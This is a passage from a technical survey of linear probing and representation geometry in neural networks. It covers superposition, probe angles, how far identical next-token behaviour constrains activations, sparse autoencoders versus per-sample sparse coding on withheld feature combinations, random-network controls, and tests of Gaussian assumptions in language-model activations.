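All the cross terms in b_i·a_j are small, so the probes work almost as well as the c_i would alone. But the cosine between a feature's probe vector and its representation vector is about 1/(1 + λ²), while the cosine between two different features' representation vectors is about λ²/(1 + λ²). With λ = 3, each feature's probe vector is about 84 degrees from its representation vector, but any two representation vectors are only about 26 degrees apart, as are any two probe vectors. The required number of dimensions is still of order k² log m, though the constant in the proof grows by a factor of (1 + λ)⁴, which is 256 for λ = 3.

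Four dimensions are enough for an exact version with two features. Let a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0) and a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0), with no noise. The table shows three pairs of probes, calculated here from these vectors. Each pair recovers both features exactly on every input.

| Probe for feature 1 | Probe for feature 2 | Cosine between the probes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 3) | (0, 1, 0, 3) | 0.9 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
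| (10, −9, 3, 0)/19 | (−9, 10, 3, 0)/19 | −0.9 |

The activations occupy only a plane in the four-dimensional space, so the data don't fully determine each probe. The first pair comes from Garg and colleagues' construction, and the last has the smallest weights that work, which a penalty on large weights would favour. A researcher could therefore find the two probe directions nearly the same, unrelated or nearly opposite, depending only on how she trained the probes.

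Garg and colleagues also prove that limiting the vectors' lengths excludes such extreme cases. If no representation or probe vector is longer than γ and every readout is accurate to within ε, the cosine between a_i and b_i is at least (1 − ε)/γ². As ε approaches 0 with γ = 1, each feature's two vectors coincide and different features become orthogonal. However, the limit on the angle between features is loose for realistic errors. With γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the upper bound on the cosine between two representation vectors is 0.55, and it rises to 0.80 with γ = 1.1.

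Keeping probe vectors short reduces the effect of noise, which benefits both networks and researchers. If every coordinate has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the readout error has standard deviation σ times the length of the probe vector. In the table, that is 3.2σ for the first pair and 0.7σ for the last. However, the angles between features can still be hard to interpret when probe vectors are short. The probe vectors in the last pair have a cosine of −0.9, while the representation vectors have a cosine of +0.9.

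### What equally good language models must share

Even perfect knowledge of a language model's behaviour would not determine the angles between its activation vectors. The model turns a text s into a final activation vector h(s) and scores each possible next token y by the dot product h(s)·u(y), where u(y) is that token's vector. Multiplying every h(s) by an invertible matrix M and every u(y) by the transpose of M⁻¹ leaves every score unchanged but can change the angles between the activation vectors.

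If M triples the first coordinate, the perpendicular representation vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Probe vectors with the same starting coordinates become (1/3, 1) and (1/3, −1), with a cosine of −0.8. The original and transformed models behave identically, and every probe gives the same score in both, but the angles differ.

If two models of the same width always predict the same next-token probabilities, their final activations can differ only by such a linear change, much as in Lee and Kondor's theorem. This requires a diversity condition: the vectors h(s) and the differences between the token vectors must each span the whole space. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) also notes that next-token prediction determines the representation at best up to such a map, not up to a rotation, which would preserve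 angles.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) drop the diversity condition and allow the models to have different widths. They prove that if two models have identical next-token probabilities, the parts of their activations that affect the scores must be linearly related. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

Some linear properties then hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. For example, suppose a linear probe on one model's h(s) gives the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" that the model would give if someone appended "Is the text written in English?" to s. If the subspaces involved lie within the part of the activations that affects the scores, every model with the same next-token probabilities has such a probe.

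Models with the same behaviour also share parallel directions within the corresponding part of the token vectors. In that part, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when the logarithms of the two pairs' probability ratios are proportional in every context, which depends only on the model's behaviour. Marconato and colleagues observe that researchers often see parallel directions in plots of whole activation vectors, where the theorem does not guarantee them. They suggest this may be because the diversity condition holds in practice, or because architecture and training favour certain solutions.

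Two real models never predict exactly the same probabilities, and a close match does not guarantee that their activations are linearly related. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs two models whose activations fall into clusters, each near the vector of its most likely token. The second model arranges the clusters in a different order, so no linear map relates the two. As the token vectors grow longer, both models become almost certain of the same answers, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of difference, approaches zero, but the activations remain just as different. Image classifiers trained on the same pictures showed similar mismatches despite performing about equally well.

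Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that closeness does imply nearly linear equivalence if one compares the scores themselves (the logits) instead of the probabilities. A small KL divergence also bounds the distance between the logits if no token's probability is below some τ, but the bound is

squared logit distance ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

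With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so a divergence of 0.001 guarantees only that the squared distance is below about 23,000, and the bound is even looser if τ is smaller. This gap matters in practice, since small image models trained to imitate a larger one preserved its linearly readable concepts much better when they matched its logits than when they matched its probabilities.

These theorems concern the last layer, and Lee and colleagues caution against using last-layer theory to justify claims about earlier layers. Nelson and colleagues have a result that covers earlier layers and approximately preserves angles. If two models compute the same outputs, and the later layers stretch or shrink small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, the activations agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error proportional to √(2L + L²). That square root is already 0.14 when L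 = 0.01, and the assumption is hard to test. For the two copies of Pythia-160M, the best rotation with uniform scaling left an average error of 15.0 per cent of the activations' diameter, compared with 13.1 per cent for the best linear map. This is modest evidence that separate training runs preserve more geometry than next-token probabilities alone require.

Transferring directions between models is another way to test how they transform. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of three language models on neutral text. They transferred mean differences with the forward map and probes with the transpose of the reverse map, as the algebra requires. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect. The loss in steering may be partly because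 the maps fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral ones.

### Reading the angle between two probes

Suppose a researcher trains probes for two concepts in the two-coordinate example. One concept shifts only the first coordinate and the other only the second, each by 1, so the concepts add perpendicular vectors. With the same correlation of 0.5 within each class, the probes are (1.33, −0.67) and (−0.67, 1.33), and their cosine is −0.8. This negative cosine comes entirely from the correlated noise, so she would be wrong to conclude from it that the model represents the concepts as near opposites.

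Two other quantities are more informative because they are the same in all models that differ only by an invertible linear map. One is b_i·a_j, the change in concept i's probe score when concept j adds its vector a_j. In the example, adding the second concept lowers the first probe's score by 0.67, half as much as adding the first concept raises it. This measures interference directly, but it requires a good estimate of a_j.

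The other is the correlation between the two probes' scores on a set of inputs, which can change when the inputs do. Here it is −0.5 within each class. If she whitens the activations and expresses the probes in the new coordinates, the cosine between the probes equals this correlation.

Exactly parallel probes justify a stronger conclusion because they give the same score on every input, apart from scale and a constant, and a linear map cannot change that. With enough data and an invertible covariance matrix, the best linear predictors of the two labels then use the same information.

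A cosine near zero between two concept vectors is weak evidence about how the concepts are related, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Lee and colleagues describe how this weakened a well-known finding that concepts which can vary separately have orthogonal vectors under a specially chosen inner product. Later work found that random concepts are nearly orthogonal too, and that whitening alone can produce this near-orthogonality.

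Estimation error also pulls cosines towards zero. Suppose that activations have 4,096 dimensions with variance 1 in each, and the class means are 3 apart, enough for 93 per cent accuracy. A researcher estimates the mean difference twice, using 1,000 new examples per class each time. Each estimate has a squared length of about 17.2, of which 9 comes from the true difference and 8.2 from noise. The cosine between the two estimates is therefore about 9/17.2, or 0.52, although both describe the same concept. Two directions for different concepts with a cosine of 0.5 could likewise be identical apart from noise. The researcher can check for this by estimating each concept's direction a second time from new examples and computing the cosine between its two estimates.

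## Controlled experiments with known features

A trained probe may do worse than the theorems about superposition allow, because its training data are limited and new inputs may combine features in new ways. To measure this, researchers generate synthetic activations from features they chose. They then know the true value of every feature on every input and can grade a probe against it, which nobody can do for a language model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same approach to check whether common benchmark scores track the true quality of interpretability methods.

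The drawback of these experiments is that the experimenter chooses the distribution as well as the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) acknowledge in *SynthSAEBench* that they do not know how many features a language model has or how strongly those features correlate, so they cannot set these numbers realistically. A simulation can show that a probe score is compatible with a particular kind of representation, but not that trained models use that kind of representation.

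### Withholding combinations of features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how well probes work on new combinations of familiar features. In most of their simulations, each input has 10 active features, whose values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A random matrix A maps the features f to a lower-dimensional representation x = Af, which is therefore exactly linear in the features. In one setting, A maps 100 features to 47 dimensions. The label is 1 when the first feature exceeds ½.

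In the training data, the first feature is active only alongside features from the first half of the list. When it is inactive, any of the others can be active, so the training data still cover every feature. In the out-of-distribution test, the first feature is always active and the other active features all come from the second half.

As before, a probe in the three-arrow example can learn the formula x₁ + x₂/√3, which gives f₁ − f₃ on texts that combine a bridge (f₁) with code (f₃). Adding training texts that combine code with French does not correct this, because the formula gives −f₃ on those texts and a threshold of ½ still classifies them correctly. If f₁ and f₃ are uniform, f₁ exceeds ½ in half of the texts that combine a bridge with code, but f₁ − f₃ exceeds ½ in only one in eight. The probe therefore misses three-quarters of the texts it should flag and classifies 62.5 per cent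 of all the bridge-and-code texts correctly.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive the accuracy for other angles when the first arrow is twice as long as the others. At 120 degrees, their formula gives 75 per cent. In the cases they analyse, every error is a failure to detect a feature that is present, which would be worse than a false alarm if the feature marked dangerous inputs.

### Sparse autoencoders and per-sample sparse coding

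The linear probe's competitors all try to recover the whole list of active features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites each activation vector x as a list h with few nonzero entries. Its encoder computes

h = s(Ex + b),

where E is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and s sets every entry below some cut-off to zero. Its decoder then rebuilds x as Dh, apart from a constant. The columns of D are the SAE's dictionary, its estimate of the feature directions. Training adjusts both parts to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping h sparse. In a "TopK" SAE, s keeps only the k largest entries.

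Each entry of h is a weighted sum of the entries of x, followed by a cut-off. It is in effect a linear probe learned without labels, so it cannot fit a nonlinear boundary either.

Per-sample sparse coding has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the h that minimises

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …),

where a larger λ favours sparser lists. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use an algorithm called FISTA, which starts from h = 0 and repeats two steps, typically 100 to 300 times. It first adjusts h to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves every entry towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero any entry that would cross it.

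The linear probe missed the bridge in the text with a bridge value of 0.9 and a code value of 0.6. For the same text, sparse coding with the true dictionary, λ = 0.01 and no negative values allowed gives (0.88, 0, 0.58). The penalty makes both values slightly too small, but the novelty of the combination doesn't affect the result because the method solves each input separately.

If the dictionary D is unknown, the researcher can learn it by alternating between estimating the lists h with D fixed and improving D with the lists fixed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested sparse coding with a learned dictionary, sparse coding with the true dictionary, several SAEs and a linear probe. To compare the methods fairly, they trained the same kind of logistic classifier to predict the label from each method's output.

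### What happened on new combinations

With the true dictionary, sparse coding classified about 97 per cent of the out-of-distribution inputs correctly, regardless of the number of features. With a learned dictionary and up to 500 features, it reached 92 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the linear probe. The SAEs did not consistently outperform the probe.

The withheld combinations may not explain all of the probe's loss of accuracy. The first feature is active in every test input, with values spread evenly around the threshold, whereas the training data also contain easy inputs where it is zero. A rough calculation, not from the paper, gives a sense of the effect. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, interference from nine other randomly chosen active features has a standard deviation of about 0.25. A readout along the first feature's own direction would then classify about 80 per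 cent of the test inputs correctly, even if the training data included every combination. In this setting the actual probe scored 68 per cent and sparse coding with a learned dictionary scored 88, so the new combinations probably lowered the probe's accuracy further.

Dictionary learning performed poorly at 10,000 features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues matched each recovered feature to a true one and averaged the correlations between their values. On inputs like the training data, this average stayed at 0.95 or above with the true dictionary but fell to about 0.3 with a learned one. With the learned dictionary, sparse coding also became less accurate than the linear probe. The probe's average correlation across all features was only 0.07, yet its readout of the first feature had an AUC of about 0.93 on new combinations of features. A good score for one label is therefore little evidence of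 how well the probe recovers the other features.

A shortage of data could explain much of this breakdown. These runs used 5,000 training examples with 10 active features each, so each feature appears in only about five examples when there are 10,000 features, compared with about 100 when there are 500. In a separate experiment with 100 features, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the appearances per feature from 10 to 100, and the average correlation for dictionary learning rose from about 0.5 to 0.98. The results therefore don't show whether dictionary learning fails at 10,000 features in general or only with so few examples of each.

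More data did not fix the SAEs' poor performance. With 100 features and up to 100,000 examples, two of the three SAE types levelled off at an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.45, and the third got worse as the data increased.

### The encoder or the dictionary

An SAE can fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder activates the wrong entries. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The average correlation mostly stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, while methods that learned their own dictionary, by alternating between estimating activations and updating the dictionary, reached 0.75 to 0.95.

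Comparing the learned directions with the true ones confirms that the dictionary was the problem. With 100 features, alternating dictionary learning found directions whose average cosine with the true ones exceeded 0.9. Most SAEs levelled off lower, although the TopK SAE reached 0.93. With 5,000 features, the average cosine for both approaches ended between about 0.2 and 0.35. The encoders were also inaccurate. One SAE activated about 120 features per input when only 10 were active, and about 99 per cent of its activations were wrong.

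Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failure to different causes in different versions of the paper. In the abstract in the UAI proceedings, they attribute it to the encoder and report that per-sample inference helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the abstract listed by ICML, they call it a dictionary-learning problem, "not an amortisation problem", where amortisation means using a fixed encoder for all inputs. They take this second view in the updated text.

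The results support the second view, though the encoder also contributes to the error. With 5,000 features and a well-chosen λ, replacing the encoder raised the average correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, but using the true dictionary gave about 0.95. In the three-feature example, a better encoder alone did not help with the new combination. An SAE with an extra encoder layer recovered the features almost perfectly on familiar combinations, but it assigned every input with the new combination to a familiar one.

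### Tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also compared the methods on two language models, where the true features are unknown. They followed a test designed by Kantamneni and colleagues, using eight text-classification datasets with tasks such as identifying a review's sentiment or a text's language. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Linear probe | SAE | Sparse coding, learned dictionary |
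|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 92.21 | 92.21 | 92.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 95.62 | 94.63 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the probe was 0.17 points on both models, or fewer than two texts in a test set of 1,000. A corrigendum replaced the standard deviations in the Gemma results with standard errors, added the probe's missing standard errors and corrected the highlighting. The conclusions did not change.

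These tests withheld no combinations of concepts from training, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark does this for concepts in natural text. The results show that sparse coding is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 directions, and that a linear probe loses almost no performance on texts like its training data. They do not show whether the probe would fail on new combinations, as it did in the simulations.

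### Why a random network passes a linear probe

Barin-Pacela and colleagues simulate linear representations on which a probe can still fail. Kutluozen and colleagues study the opposite case, where a probe succeeds although most of the representation is unrelated to the probed factors. For example, a linear probe recovered two hidden numbers from their untrained network, described in the first section.

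A linear probe can succeed on random functions of the input, such as cosines with random frequencies and offsets, because a sufficiently smooth target can be written as an average of infinitely many such functions, each multiplied by a suitable coefficient. Averaging over only d randomly drawn functions gives an estimate of the target whose mean squared error shrinks like 1/d. A linear probe can compute this estimate because it is a weighted sum of the d functions.

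Kutluozen and colleagues prove that a linear probe can decode k factors with a total mean squared error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ).

Here K bounds the size of the random functions, and R measures how complicated the factors are as functions of the input. The theorem holds even if the network has learned nothing. This is why researchers use random-network controls, in which they probe an untrained copy of the same architecture. The difference between the probe scores on the trained and untrained networks shows how much training added to what the architecture and inputs already provide.

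### Predicting the activations from the factors

A linear probe predicts the factors from the activations. Kutluozen and colleagues propose also making the opposite prediction. Let f list the known factors, and write

x = Af + μ + ε,

where μ is a constant vector and ε is the part of the activations that has zero covariance with the factors. The first diagnostic, reverse predictivity, is the share of the activations' variance that the factors predict linearly:

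R²_rev = V_f / (V_f + V_ε),

where V_f is the total variance of Af, summed over coordinates, and V_ε is that of ε. For example, suppose two coordinates hold two factors exactly, and 98 others hold curved functions of the input that have zero covariance with the factors. If every coordinate has variance 1, a linear probe recovers both factors perfectly, but R²_rev is only 0.02.

A few factors can account for only a few dimensions, so even a perfect arrangement may not reach 1. If the factors vary in r independent ways, and v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … ≥ v_d are the variances along the principal directions of x, then

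R²_rev ≤ (v₁ + … + v_r) / (v₁ + … + v_d).

Dividing R²_rev by this ceiling makes different networks easier to compare.

The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, measures whether the leading principal directions are linear functions of the factors. It is

SC = (R₁² + … + R_r²) / r,

where R_i² is the share of variance along the i-th principal direction that the factors predict linearly. The third is transfer, the score of a probe trained under one condition and tested under another. Kutluozen and colleagues use the term "linear world model" for a representation in which V_ε is small compared with V_f. Such a representation should do well on all three.

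They checked the diagnostics in their simulation, which has two hidden numbers as its factors, each uniform between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random cosines transforms the factors, and a small network processes the result. They trained some networks to report the factors through a linear readout and left others untrained. For the transfer test, they fitted the probe on points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out. The table shows R² for networks with 1,024 units.

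| Network | Linear probe | Reverse predictivity | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trained, without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Untrained | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.89 |

These networks differ in reverse predictivity but not in linear probe performance. A readout needs large weights to extract a factor from a direction with little variance, so the penalty on large weights favours networks in which the factors have high variance.

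The other two diagnostics are worse at separating trained from untrained networks when the networks are wide. Spectral concentration stayed close to 1 in trained networks but rose from 0.16 with 4 units to 0.71 with 1,024 in untrained ones. Transfer also improved with width in untrained networks. A fairly high value on either measure is therefore weak evidence without a random-network control of the same width.

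### Six vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six trained image models on drawn scenes of four people and two animals, whose 12 position coordinates they knew exactly. They drew the scenes in two styles, underwater and American West, to test whether a probe trained on one style worked on the other. Each table cell gives the value for the trained model and then for an untrained copy. Transfer is the correlation between predicted and true positions in the style the probe was not trained on.

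| Model | Linear probe, R² | Reverse predictivity | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
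| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Training clearly increased the share of variance explained by the positions in every model. But that share was only 26 to 38 per cent of the ceiling, so none of the models comes close to a linear world model of these positions. Within the DINOv3 family, positions could be decoded better from the larger models but explained less of their variance. This is unsurprising, because general-purpose models represent many other things.

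A probe's settings can distort a random-network control. With a fixed penalty on the probe's weights, a probe on the untrained base DINOv3 model had an R² of 0.33. The untrained model's activations vary much less than the trained model's, so the same penalty restricted its probe more. When Kutluozen and colleagues chose the penalty by cross-validation, the untrained model's R² doubled to 0.66, while the trained model's rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. A researcher who used the fixed penalty would have greatly overestimated what training added.

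The same diagnostics gave confusing results on simpler images. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of images showing one object in a plain room, a linear probe reached 0.96 on both the trained and the untrained DINOv3 base model, but reverse predictivity was 0.11 for the trained model and 0.67 for the untrained one. The factors already explain most of the pixel variation in these images, so they also explain most of the variation in an untrained network that stays close to its input. The comparison depends on how the factors are encoded, and the trained model scored slightly higher when hues were represented as plain numbers instead of points on a circle.

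On 20,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the results looked more like those for the drawn scenes. Trained models reached 28 to 36 per cent of the ceiling and untrained ones 7 to 11 per cent.

Low values on these diagnostics rule out a linear world model of the chosen factors. The untrained networks on 3D Shapes got high values, so high values do not establish such a model. Because the diagnostics are linear, a factor that the network stores accurately along a curve gets a low value.

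Low reverse predictivity also doesn't rule out a linear representation in the sense of x = Af. Suppose a layer stores 1,000 independent features with equal variances and directions of length 1. Each feature then accounts for a thousandth of the variance, so its reverse predictivity is about 0.001, even though the representation is exactly linear. Under superposition, we should therefore expect a low value for a single concept in a language model.

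### Correlated features and unequal frequencies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a simulation with more of the structure they expect in language models. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active on a typical input. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

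Linear probes had an average F1 score of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of a feature's occurrences that the probe detects. It is a better measure than accuracy here because most features are active on less than 1 per cent of inputs. The best SAE had an F1 of about 0.88, even though the simulated features were exactly linear.

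The probes' success is consistent with the failures that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not withhold any combinations, and their probes only had to detect whether a feature was active. An active feature usually had a strength of 4 to 5. If the directions were random, interference from the other active features would have a standard deviation of about a fifth of that. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' probe had to separate values just above ½ from values just below it, with interference of about 0.25. Probes can therefore detect features almost perfectly on familiar data even when a representation stores 21 features per dimension.

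When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations better but detected individual features slightly less well. They attribute this to SAEs merging correlated features into one entry.

Prieto and colleagues' word-list networks relied on correlations, much as in the "Christmas" and "December" example. One network reconstructed "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members with an R² above 0.5 on ordinary passages. When each word appeared alone in the input, the R² was close to zero.

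Whether a linear readout can recover a feature also depends on how common the feature is. In a network that represented 10,000 words in 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues classed the 522 most frequent words as linearly recoverable from superposition, using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold. Another 4,073 words reached that threshold only with a nonlinear readout. A researcher who probed only common words would therefore overestimate how well a linear readout recovers the layer's features.

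Correlations between inputs also affect whether the angles between features reflect structure in the data. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), researchers trained small networks ten times on the same kind of data and compared the cosines between class directions across runs. With uncorrelated inputs, the cosines from different runs had an average correlation of only about 0.17, so the angles were mostly accidents of training. With correlations across all the inputs, the average was 0.80 to 0.92. An angle that recurs across training runs is therefore better evidence of structure in the data than an angle from a single model.

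### What transfer tests can detect

A probe can fail to transfer to new data when the representation is exactly linear, and it can succeed on an untrained network, so transfer is not a decisive test of a linear representation. In the experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, the probe did poorly on new combinations of features even though the activations were an exact linear sum of the features. Kutluozen and colleagues withheld half of the combinations of two factors on 3D Shapes when training their probes. On those combinations, the probe had an R² of 0.96 for the untrained DINOv3 base model and 0.95 for the trained one.

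The likely reason is the number of factors that vary relative to the number of dimensions. The 3D Shapes images vary in only six ways, and the network has 768 dimensions to separate them in. When 100 features share 47 dimensions, the other features interfere with a probe for any one of them. Training adapts the probe to the interference present in the training data, but new combinations of features produce different interference.

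A transfer test shows whether a particular probe works on particular new inputs. A researcher can add two comparisons to learn about the representation as well. If a probe on an untrained copy of the model transfers equally well, the result is not evidence that training produced the representation. If the linear probe fails but a nonlinear decoder succeeds on the same new combinations, the layer still contains the information, and the failure comes from the linear readout.

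## Measurements on trained language models

The true features of a trained language model are unknown, so researchers cannot check a probe against them as they can in a simulation. They can still measure how the activations are distributed and compare probes whose scores should match under one assumption and differ under another. For example, if a nonlinear probe clearly outperforms a well-fitted linear one, that rules out the shared-covariance Gaussian model. Matching scores are weaker evidence for the model, because many other distributions would also produce them.

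### The shape of single coordinates

Most measurements of a distribution's shape are made on one coordinate at a time. A common summary is excess kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the standardised variable, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and large when a variable occasionally takes extreme values.

*Expected Attention* (2025) finds that the activations entering a transformer's layers have a single peak and look roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. It also cites earlier work in which the values inside those layers were closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian and an excess kurtosis of 3.

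For probing, the distribution of activations within a class matters more than the overall distribution. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) examined each neuron's activations over texts about a single concept. In Llama and GPT-2, the skewness and kurtosis of these activations were close to those of a normal distribution, and nearly all of GPT-2's neurons passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of normality with a 10 per cent tolerance.

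Without a tolerance, the test rejects even tiny departures from normality when there is enough data. *RDQ* (2026), a paper on compressing models, applied the test to LLaMA-3-8B without mentioning a tolerance and reports that 27 of the 32 layers failed, although it also lists six that passed, which would leave 26. One failing layer had two separate peaks, which is more than a tiny departure, but it would still fit the shared-covariance model if each peak belonged to a different class.

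Some papers measure a different distribution. *Sliding Networks* (2026) measures how the entries within a single activation vector are distributed. In a small transformer, the output of the first block had an excess kurtosis of −0.12, close to normal. Inside that block, just before the nonlinear function, all 16 vectors measured had an excess kurtosis between 29 and 79.

The Gaussian assumption in probing is about how each coordinate varies across inputs, which a histogram of one vector's entries doesn't show. Suppose the entries of a fixed vector v were drawn from a normal distribution, and a model outputs v for every positive review and −v for every negative one. Each activation vector then has a bell-shaped histogram, but each coordinate takes only two values across reviews.

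### Outliers and vector lengths

*The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) suggests that residual connections help heavy tails survive in transformers. A layer that mixes many coordinates brings its output closer to normal, but a residual connection adds the layer's input back to its output, which preserves extreme values. For example, an equal mix of 100 independent coordinates has a hundredth of their excess kurtosis, while adding independent normal noise of equal variance to a single coordinate only reduces its excess kurtosis to a quarter.

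The most extreme values are called massive activations. They always occur in the same few coordinates, typically at the first token. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to remove them by giving models with 160 and 290 million parameters a separate, protected channel for their answers. The outlier reappeared inside the new channel, and a sparsity penalty on the channel made the outlier larger.

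An outlier coordinate can ruin a probe that uses the raw difference between class means. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 100 and 4,095 others each have a standard deviation of 1, then with 1,000 examples per class, the estimation error is about 4.5 in the outlier and about 2.9 in all the others combined. A covariance-corrected probe is less vulnerable because it gives high-variance coordinates less weight.

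From the fourth layer of LLaMA-3.1-8B onwards, activation vectors vary little in length. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured them on 5,918 question–answer pairs and found that the standard deviation of the length was between 1.7 and 8.0 per cent of its mean. These measurements are compatible both with activations that lie on a sphere, and are therefore not Gaussian, and with Gaussian activations, because high-dimensional Gaussian vectors also have nearly constant length. If the activations were Gaussian with mean zero and equal variance in 4,096 independent coordinates, the standard deviation would be 1.1 per cent of the mean, and unequal variances would raise it.

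### Clusters and unequal covariances

Even if every coordinate is normal within each class, the coordinates may not be jointly normal, and the classes may not share a covariance matrix. Several recent results suggest that a single covariance matrix is too simple.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) builds on earlier findings that activations cluster by meaning, and models activations as a mixture of many Gaussians, each with its own centre and its own few directions of variation. A good fit would not prove that the clusters are real, since a mixture with enough components can approximate almost any distribution. But if a class spans several of these regions, its distribution is a mixture, and a linear probe can fail to separate it from other classes.

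Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, work out what unequal covariances mean for steering. If the positive and negative classes are Gaussian with means μ₊ and μ₋ and covariances Σ₊ and Σ₋, the direction that raises the log-odds fastest is

Σ₊⁻¹(μ₊ − x) − Σ₋⁻¹(μ₋ − x).

With equal covariances, x cancels and the same steering vector works for every input. Otherwise, the best direction depends on the current activation. In tests on truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), steering with a quadratic probe worked as well as or better than steering with a constant vector. The linear probe is a special case of the quadratic one, so we learn little when they perform equally well. The improvements are modest evidence against equal covariances, although other departures from the assumed distributions could also favor a quadratic probe.

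*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) is more favourable to the Gaussian model. It trained probes to detect false answers and measured how much of their success came from the difference between the class means.

| What the classifier used | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction only | 0.834 |
| That direction and four others | 0.891 |
| LDA with a regularised covariance matrix | 0.920 |
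| Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean-difference direction | 0.499 |
| Logistic regression after equalising the class means | 0.503 |

The operations in the last two rows both make the class means equal, and *LEACE* proves that a linear probe then fails for any distribution. These rows therefore do not show that the signal is only a shift in the mean, since a nonlinear signal could remain.

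Logistic regression outperformed LDA by 0.032, although LDA would be optimal if the shared-covariance model held exactly and data were plentiful. The paper suggests that the activations may not be Gaussian, or that the penalty on large weights helped by selecting useful features. Either way, correcting for covariance closed 73 per cent of the gap between the mean difference and logistic regression, so the Gaussian model is a useful approximation here.

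### A Gaussian probe for grammar

Earlier work built the Gaussian assumption into the probe itself. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) looked for the coordinates of a word's vector that encode grammatical properties such as tense and number. Choosing 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates one at a time, with a new neural probe for each candidate, would require training about 38,400 probes per property.

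"Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection" fits one Gaussian to each class, with its own mean and covariance matrix. Any subset of jointly normal coordinates is also jointly normal, with a mean and covariance that can be copied from the full ones, so the fitted model provides a probe for every subset without retraining. Across 36 languages, about 35 coordinates captured most of what the probe could find in BERT. About 10 were enough for fastText, an older model that gives each word a fixed vector.

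The Gaussian assumption also made the probe miss some information. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues show two fastText coordinates that are informative about number in Portuguese but are not jointly Gaussian. Their probe had not favoured this pair, and they found it only by fitting a mixture that allowed heavier tails. They also saw the estimated information fall as they added coordinates, although adding coordinates cannot reduce the true information.

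*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) measured this problem on 29 combinations of language and grammatical property. It scored each probe by the share of uncertainty about the property that the probe removed. The score is negative when the probe's probabilities are worse than always predicting the overall frequencies of the property's values.

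| BERT coordinates used | Gaussian probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 50 | −1.20 | −0.18 |
| 100 | −3.97 | −0.06 |
| 250 | −61.7 | 0.24 |
| 500 | −414 | 0.59 |
| 768 | −1,067 | 0.78 |

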